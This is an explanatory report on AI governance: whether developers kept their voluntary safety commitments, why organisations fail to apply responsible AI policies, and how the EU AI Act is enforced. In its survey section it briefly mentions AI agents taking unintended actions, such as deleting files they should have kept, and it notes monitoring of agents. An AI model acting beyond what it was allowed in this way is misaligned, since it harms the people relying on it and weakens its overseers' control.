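5. Offer an amnesty. For 60 days, employees can disclose which tools they have used and what data they entered, without punishment if they acted in good faith. The studies above did not test amnesties, but fear of a bad reaction is one reason people hide their use. The insurer must make clear that an amnesty does not cover deliberate theft or remove its own legal duty to report a data breach.
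6. Review the results every quarter. The insurer compares the number of unapproved tools it detects with the answers to an anonymous survey. If detections fall while reported use stays the same, employees have probably moved to their phones, and the insurer should find out what the approved tools lack before it blocks anything else.

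## Do AI developers keep their published commitments?

AI developers have kept some of their published commitments and rewritten others, and in many cases nobody outside the company can tell whether a commitment was kept. Most of these commitments are voluntary and carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. Researchers have checked them mainly by reading what companies publish, which shows what a company says about its conduct but gives only indirect evidence of the conduct itself.

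### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about generative AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each indicator for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

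The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises varied widely:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
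| Study risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The 92% is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received most of their points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

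Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives companies' average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in the detailed tables. The text also states that no company earned full marks, so 17% is probably the intended figure. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

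All these scores describe the end of 2024. Companies have replaced their leading models several times since then, and a company that first published its security rules in 2025 would still have a zero.

### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes, so a company can score zero without having broken its promise. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines and closely supervises the few people who can reach them would score zero if it said nothing in public for fear of helping thieves. So would a company that leaves its weights on a shared drive. A company that develops hardly any models, and so has few weights to protect, could also score zero.

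The companies had promised to protect the weights but had not promised to publish how they do it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that full openness about security measures could make them less effective. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so complete silence does not seem necessary.

The companies promised to report their safety tests publicly, so if a careful search finds none, that is fairly good evidence that a company broke its promise. All 16 companies reported what their leading model could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. One possible defence for the other 11 is that they had released no model that required a report. The July 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's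 own best.

A score of one has limits too. The evidence comes from the company, and the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can also earn a one without the promise having changed its behaviour. Companies would describe their models' abilities even without a promise to the White House, because doing so attracts customers.

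Some promises were too vague to test properly. The companies committed to "advancing privacy", for instance, without saying how far or by when. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement between the two scorers. A company has little reason to fear breaking a promise if two people who have studied it closely cannot agree on whether it was kept.

### Grades from an expert panel

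The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment that relies on expert judgement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence, which ran to 3 June 2026, included company documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The best overall grade was a C+, and three companies failed.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
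|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

(One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

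The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. This is probably partly because companies with better practices are more willing to answer questions, and partly because the answers gave reviewers more to reward. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so a C+ could mean that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B+ and others a D.

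The index also covers military work, lawsuits over users' deaths and performance on safety tests, in addition to whether companies keep their commitments. A company that promised very little and kept those promises would still get a bad grade. This is reasonable for an assessment of safety, but it means that an F does not measure how many promises a company broke.

The institute is a campaigning organisation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". The indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and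 whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

These two indicators probably matter little, because with equal weights they could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14, too little to alter the order of the top four. The panel's outlook is more likely to affect how strictly it grades. Reviewers who think the industry has no credible plan for controlling very advanced AI will give every company low marks for existential safety, as they did here. The ranking is therefore more informative than the letter grades.

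Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among 16 companies that signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to develop a safety framework for severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published a framework two years later. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about some indicators, but an open-weight developer can write a safety framework as easily as any other developer, so the missing frameworks are one of the clearer cases of a broken commitment.

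### Pledges to pause

In its most serious finding about promises, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop development if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated.

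Anthropic's change is the best documented. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and some laws now require large developers to have one. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help with making biological weapons, and listed the safeguards a model would need at each one. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

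| Situation | Earlier versions | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Some safeguards that Anthropic will keep regardless of competitors, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Pause until safeguards are ready | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
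| Competitors lack similar safeguards | From October 2024, Anthropic may lower its own | No general duty to pause, though it would "strongly consider" doing so |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |

The new wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the old promise and traces its escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old promise was therefore already conditional, with the condition set out in a footnote.

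Many people read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a binding commitment. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. That is one person's recollection, but Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

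Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

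Anthropic (2026) adds two practical reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds turned out to be hard to judge. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have come out. Second, the strongest safeguards may be more than any single company can put in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, which describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

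Williams and Freund mention that the old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the pledge. The company says it had hoped governments would act by the time its models became this capable, but that they have moved slowly. But every other developer can use the same argument, and if each will be strict only when the others are, none has to go first. The index's reviewers expect this to produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

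Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They think a company should be honest about its limits rather than maintain a promise it would not honour, and they had never thought a pause likely. They also value what Anthropic added: regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only by its staff, and a public list of safety goals. But they still believe that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that releases a model while reporting that the risk is too high will attract less attention than one that breaks a famous promise.

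On the public evidence, Anthropic did not break the pledge but changed it before facing a case that would have required a pause. Still, a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep, and people who relied on this one have a reasonable complaint. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and nobody outside can veto them. The policy went through nine versions in less than three years, though most of the revisions were small.

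By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

### What companies disclose

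When AI developers disclose less, their other promises become harder to check, because outsiders depend heavily on published information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

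Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, on usage data and on monitoring, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For example, if ten companies averaged 58 in both years and four newcomers averaged 15, the overall average would drop to about 46, although no company had become more secretive. Harder indicators would lower it further.

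Stanford HAI's summary, that AI companies "grew less transparent", is therefore stronger than the two averages can support. To test it, researchers would have to score the same companies on the same questions in both years. The 2025 figure does show that the average developer disclosed less than half of the information the index covers.

Companies are also selective about which test results they publish. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models from 2025 on nine well-known tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and nine tests of responsible AI, covering safety, fairness or truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for ability and only five of the 63 for responsible AI. Three of those five were for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, in the White House scores, 16 companies reported their models' abilities and five reported safety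 evaluations.

Most of the companies run their own safety tests, so these gaps do not mean that they skipped testing. Some public tests may be out of date or a poor fit for a particular product. For example, a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be useless for medical diagnosis. The companies also had not promised to use these nine tests. But a developer that chooses its own tests can pick those its model does well on, and customers who want to compare two models' safety will usually find no common measure.

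### Promises that companies acted on

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for more capable models. They included tighter security for model weights and classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, which is plausible because the classifiers took substantial work and the company had named them as a condition of release.

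But Anthropic also changed the security standard in the same month. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's record of revisions, the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. This change made the company's promise slightly easier to meet, and the company then met it.

Anthropic has also reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay is trivial, and the longer interval may well produce better tests. The case is more interesting because outsiders would probably never have known about the lapses if the company had not reported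 them.

Some of Anthropic's smaller promises were easier to keep. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its new safety goals by launching research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can read the sabotage report, but they have to take the company's word that it met the two goals. Launching security projects is also much easier than securing model weights.

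Keeping the promise did not mean giving up a release in any of these cases. It is harder to keep a promise when a model is ready to sell but fails its safety tests, and the company's leaders may then make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised a rule that lets OpenAI's leaders override its internal safety advisory group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of senior executives.

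### How much outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. They noted that Anthropic had no independent audit and that Google DeepMind had no formal one.

Some companies bring in outside testers, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay theirs, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish what they find. Payment does not invalidate a test, but it gives a tester who hopes for another contract a reason to be lenient. Readers also can't judge a favourable result without knowing whether the tester could have published an unfavourable one.

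The lack of independent checks also limits the other assessments, because their scores rely on public documents. A zero from Wang and colleagues can understate what a secretive company does, while a company that publishes a lot can look better than it is because it chooses what to include.

The methods differ in what they can establish even about a single promise. Suppose a company has promised to test each model for dangerous abilities before release:

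| Method | Evidence | What a good result establishes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of public documents, as by Wang and colleagues | The company's published test report | The company says that it ran the tests | Poor tests; good tests that it kept private |
| Expert grades, as by the Future of Life Institute | The same report, news coverage and survey answers | The experts consider the described tests adequate | False or incomplete descriptions |
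| Review with private access, as Anthropic's policy provides for | Unpublished results that the company agrees to share | The company's conclusion follows from that evidence | Evidence that the company did not share |
| Repeat tests by outsiders | The model itself | Other testers get the same results | Dangers that neither group tested for |

The more revealing methods depend more on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's current policy requires an external review only when a risk report covers a model that could replace or dramatically speed up the company's researchers and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The company's leaders or trustees decide whether a report meets the second condition, and the trustees can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

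External testing can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that writes code or runs research for its developer poses some risk as soon as staff start using it.

Companies could make their promises much easier to check with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after each set of promises, listing what the company did about each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already matches its commitments to its actions. A stricter version of that page would add a deadline for each promise, the evidence that would count as fulfilment and the name of an outsider who has seen that evidence. It would also keep the old wording whenever the company changed a promise.

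## Why do organisations with responsible AI policies often fail to apply them?

Organisations often fail to apply their responsible AI policies because the staff who would apply them lack the skills, time or authority, and because much of the benefit would go to people outside the organisation. A company can write a policy in a few meetings, but applying it may mean paying for tests, delaying a launch or withdrawing a product that sells. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and little of it concerns generative AI.

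### What companies report about themselves

In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Practice improved more slowly, with average maturity rising from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. A score of 1 means that an organisation has developed basic practices, 2 that it is integrating them into its work, 3 that all the necessary practices are in place, and 4 that comprehensive practices are fully operational. Asia-Pacific scored highest, at 2.5, though the survey left out China.

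Respondents also reported which risks they considered relevant and which ones their organisation was actively mitigating. These are some of the results for 2025:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
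| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |

The gap between considering a risk relevant and mitigating it is widest for unintended system actions, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept. About a third of the organisations that consider this risk relevant are not actively mitigating it, assuming that every organisation that mitigates it also considers it relevant.

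The narrow gap for inaccuracy offers limited reassurance because the figures combine all kinds of mitigation. A company could say it mitigates the risk if staff check 400 answers a month, or if a line under the chat window warns that AI makes mistakes. Companies can also stop recognising a risk. The share that considered equity and fairness a relevant risk fell from 34% to 30% in a year, and the share that mitigated it fell from 29% to 22%.

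Companies became less confident about handling AI incidents. The share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that rated it "good" fell from 39% to 24%. Their responses may have worsened, but the companies may also have become better at judging them. A company that has never had to withdraw a chatbot at short notice can easily overestimate its ability to do so.

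It is unclear whether all the organisations rated their response or only the 8% that reported an incident. If 1,000 took part each year and only that 8% answered, the ratings would come from about 80 organisations. The fall in "excellent" ratings could then easily be due to chance, but chance would still not easily explain the combined fall in "excellent" and "good" ratings, from 67% to 42%.

Another result suggests that some of these judgements are guesses. A quarter of respondents in 2025 said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, although only 8% of organisations reported any incident in either year. Some respondents may have been thinking of earlier years or of errors too small to meet the survey's definition, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

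### What practitioners report

Business leaders answered that survey, but the people who build and test AI systems describe more neglect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Most relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review.

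Research shows that practice has improved. In studies from before about 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and tests for bias often depended on one motivated employee. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated roles, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. Some employees' performance targets even include this documentation.

Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which avoids the risk that a second group cared more about ethics than the first. The participants perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. However, ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate between the two rounds, so company policies may not have caused the shift. A change in how people talk about ethics also doesn't show that they build different systems.

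In Bughin's 2024 survey, more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies, but many acknowledged that applying them was difficult. Organisations struggled to use guidelines that large technology companies had published, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. For example, a rule that a system must be fair is little help to someone choosing the training data.

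Of the 161 papers in the review, more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise, more than 120 that companies give responsible AI work low priority, and more than 100 that tools and guidelines are too abstract. These complaints are persistent, but the counts don't measure what share of companies they apply to. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so they may be quicker to notice neglect.

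Most of the studies concern systems that predict or classify, such as credit-scoring models, where a team can compare error rates between groups. A chatbot can give many different answers, and practitioners in several studies struggled to define a fair one. Deng and colleagues also call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different. The findings about money and authority probably apply to generative AI too, because chatbots also have launch dates and budgets, but the findings about particular tools are less likely to apply.

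### What developers record

Software projects offer evidence that does not depend on interviews. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study by Foalem and others of 85 collaborative open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers mostly logged technical information, such as training metrics and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures, privacy settings or results for subgroups.

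These developers had already installed the relevant tools, so they were probably more interested in responsible AI than most. Yet someone investigating a bias complaint a year later would find little evidence in their logs. The study does not show that nobody ran the tests, because the developers may have kept results elsewhere and companies may log more in their private systems.

Zampetti and others examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring drift or checking a model after release. An experiment tracker is useful to a developer immediately, whereas drift monitoring can require changes to the whole system and may not bring any benefit for months. But many open-source projects never serve real users and do not need drift monitoring, so this is weaker evidence about companies.

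### Skills, budgets and ownership

Gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey. The share of respondents who cited them rose from 51% to 59%, even as policies spread. Companies may have discovered these gaps only when they tried to apply their new policies.

A lack of skills can make a test misleading. In a 2022 study led by Deng, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because other information, such as a history of part-time work, can indirectly reveal a person's sex. Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. If a biased model had a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness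 metrics overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a team that checked enough of them could still find a favourable number.

Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was difficult to hire experts and train existing staff. One told Rao and colleagues that an organisation without enough experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". If so, the companies least able to apply their policies may also overrate themselves in surveys.

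Budgets were the second most common obstacle in the survey, at 48%. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 22% planned to spend $50 million or more on responsible AI; $50 million is less than 0.2% of $30 billion. Most companies with under $1 billion in revenue expected to spend less than $5 million.

Funding does not help much if the launch date leaves no time for the work. Practitioners in studies by Lancaster and others (2024) and Smith and others (2025) said that unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. Deng and colleagues say that start-ups face greater difficulties because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

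Only 14% of survey respondents cited a lack of executive support, although the low priority given to responsible AI is among the most common complaints in the practitioner studies. Part of the explanation may be that the respondents were business leaders, who were assessing support from people like themselves. An executive can sincerely support responsible AI and still refuse to postpone a release for it, which the engineer who asked for more time may see as giving it low priority.

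Ownership of AI governance looks clear in the survey but is much less clear in practice. Only 5% of organisations said that no department was mainly responsible for it, down from 9% a year earlier, and information security was the most common owner, at 21%. But Nirujan and colleagues found that engineers, subject experts, business teams and governance staff differ in what they know, which makes it hard to decide who should define, build and maintain each control. A security department may be good at preventing data leaks but unable to tell whether a chatbot's answer about flood cover is right, so the company also has to decide who checks the answers.

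### Competition and weak incentives

A company may have the skills and budget to monitor its system but still lose money by doing so. Suppose the insurer could spend £8,000 a month on checks that prevent 200 wrong answers, each of which would cost a customer £100 on average. Customers would save £20,000, far more than the checks cost. But if only 5% of them would have noticed the error and obtained compensation, the insurer would save £1,000 and so lose £7,000 a month overall. A scandal or a fine could change this calculation, which is one reason practitioners mention regulation when they ask managers for money.

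Participants in the NIST workshops described similar incentives. One said that developers need customers' support to build monitoring tools, because customers otherwise have no reason to pay for them. Others mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents and a culture of "move fast and break things" even where mistakes can do serious harm.

Competition makes such incentives stronger. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues predict that developers of agents may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", to keep monitoring what the agent does. A developer that accepts this tax alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic similarly feared that less careful rivals would overtake it if it paused alone.

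Procedures that should make AI safer can also cause delays. One workshop participant complained that compliance had become so burdensome that an organisation could take months to approve a low-risk study of how people use a system.

A policy can be useful to a company even if nobody applies it. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with the personnel procedures that US companies adopted in response to anti-discrimination law. Legal scholars have found that courts can treat such procedures as evidence of diligence even when a company's practices have not changed. The reviewers think something similar may already be happening with AI, and practitioners in several studies feared their own work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. It would be hard to prove that a particular company adopted a policy only for show, because a company that meant to apply its policy but didn't fund the work would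 look much the same from outside.

### Tools that do not fit the work

Many responsible AI tools test a finished model's outputs, but some important decisions come earlier, when a team defines the problem and chooses the data. General tools also miss what matters in a particular product. For example, fairness software for classifiers is little help in judging whether a chatbot becomes manipulative over a long conversation.

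A tool can also create more work than staff can handle. Nirujan and colleagues cite research in which badly adjusted monitoring systems produced many alerts with little guidance on how to respond, so some teams ignored the alerts or switched the monitoring off. Similarly, documentation that developers write by hand after the work is finished becomes inaccurate as soon as someone changes the model.

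Tools that fit into existing work seem more promising. Bhat and colleagues built one that prompts developers to document a model in the program where they write its code. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers, 19 of which proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of development. But only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment, so researchers know much more about what practitioners find difficult than about which remedies work.

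### Why principles work better in medicine

Even with better tools and larger budgets, there may be a more basic problem with relying on principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. At least 84 initiatives had by then published AI principles, which resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. He argued that principles guide doctors' behaviour because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

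- Shared aims. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
- Professional history and norms. Medicine has revised its standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
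- Proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases help doctors decide what a principle requires.
- Strong legal and professional accountability. A doctor who seriously neglects a patient can lose the right to practise, while most software developers have no licence to lose.

Mittelstadt also argued that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. In the case of the insurer's fast payment queue, one manager could want to admit everyone with a qualifying claim, another could want equal shares of English and Polish speakers, and both could sincerely sign a statement in favour of fairness. Their agreement on the word does not justify either rule, so the insurer has to defend whichever one it chooses.

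Hospitals also need money, and private companies develop many medicines, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation protects patients from these commercial pressures and that AI users had no comparable protection. He accepted that the principles-based approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to regulation with clear fiduciary duties towards users.

Parts of his argument are weaker now than in 2019. Companies have more methods for applying principles, though few of the methods have good evidence behind them, and new laws have created some accountability. But the lack of shared aims remains, since the AI Act gives companies duties without requiring them to put users' interests first. Developers also still have no equivalent of a medical licence, despite the new specialist roles that Deng and colleagues describe.

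### Can people work out principles through practice?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people learn what a principle requires partly by applying it. This challenges the idea that principles are finished instructions which companies then fail to follow. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems that combat human trafficking. For one team, a general commitment to privacy had not settled whether to add workers' photographs to a screening tool to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that the photographs could put workers at too much risk.

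The interviews also test Mittelstadt's point about shared aims, because all the participants wanted to combat exploitation but disagreed about what this required. One participant's organisation built a support chatbot with no user accounts, no record of internet addresses and a button for leaving quickly, in case an abuser was watching. Another, who worked with dark-web intelligence, wanted to combine as much data as possible to find victims, "regardless of any repercussions". A shared aim is therefore not enough, which is consistent with Mittelstadt's view that medicine also needed common norms and accountability.

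Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | A participant had little to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling | Involve affected people when defining the problem |
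| Another aim outweighs it | A participant who worked on supply-chain software said that revenue had to come first | Record who made the trade-off and why |
| Nobody can act on it | A researcher wanted to work closely with future users but lacked the resources and mandate | Provide money and authority |
| It does not last in the product | Tools fell out of use after staff left | Make someone responsible for maintenance |

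In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, the 15-point gap for unintended system actions could include both companies that chose speed over safety and companies whose staff had no budget to act. Recording the trade-off between speed and safety could help the first group but would do little for the second.

The study is small and relies on what people said about their work in one unusual field. The researchers did not observe the systems in use or interview trafficking survivors. Its account of how principles develop is plausible, but it also reveals the danger that people who decide what a principle means as they work can choose a meaning that suits them. The participant who worked with dark-web intelligence reduced data protection to securing the data they already held. A company could similarly reduce fairness to whichever metric its model passes, unless someone outside the team has the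 power to reject that interpretation.

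## Which responsible AI duties can be enforced, and are they?

By December 2026, authorities could enforce rules on banned uses, labelling and the largest AI models, but most legal duties to monitor a system in use had not begun. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. Most decided cases about AI output therefore rest on older law, such as data protection and the rules against misleading customers.

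### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The Act separates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from AI systems, the products built on models. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III), or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). The table includes changes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The figures for maximum fines come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

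| Who | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers of any system | Avoid banned practices | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most powerful models, also assess risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
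| Providers and deployers of chatbots and content generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Test and document the system, monitor it after release and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | €15 million or 3% |
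| Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign trained overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | The same dates | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two amounts is the limit for a large company, while small companies face the lower one.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and any system that is part of a very large online platform. National authorities supervise the rest. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT. The insurer's assistant from earlier sections is built on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it if the insurer operated in the EU.

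The amendment gives the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect offices, order a company to explain its system or preserve records, and impose daily penalties until the company complies. A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. A company that breaks a binding commitment faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable, but only after the AI Office has found reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act.

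Deployers' duties are the most relevant to unmonitored use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must monitor the system as the provider instructs, and suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer must tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

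These rules address two of the complaints from the NIST workshops. They require somebody to have the authority to act on a problem, and they require deployers to pass information along the chain by reporting any serious incident they identify to the provider first and then to the authorities. But the monitoring duty depends on the provider's instructions. If the only instruction is to "review outputs regularly", a deployer could read ten answers a month and argue that it had complied.

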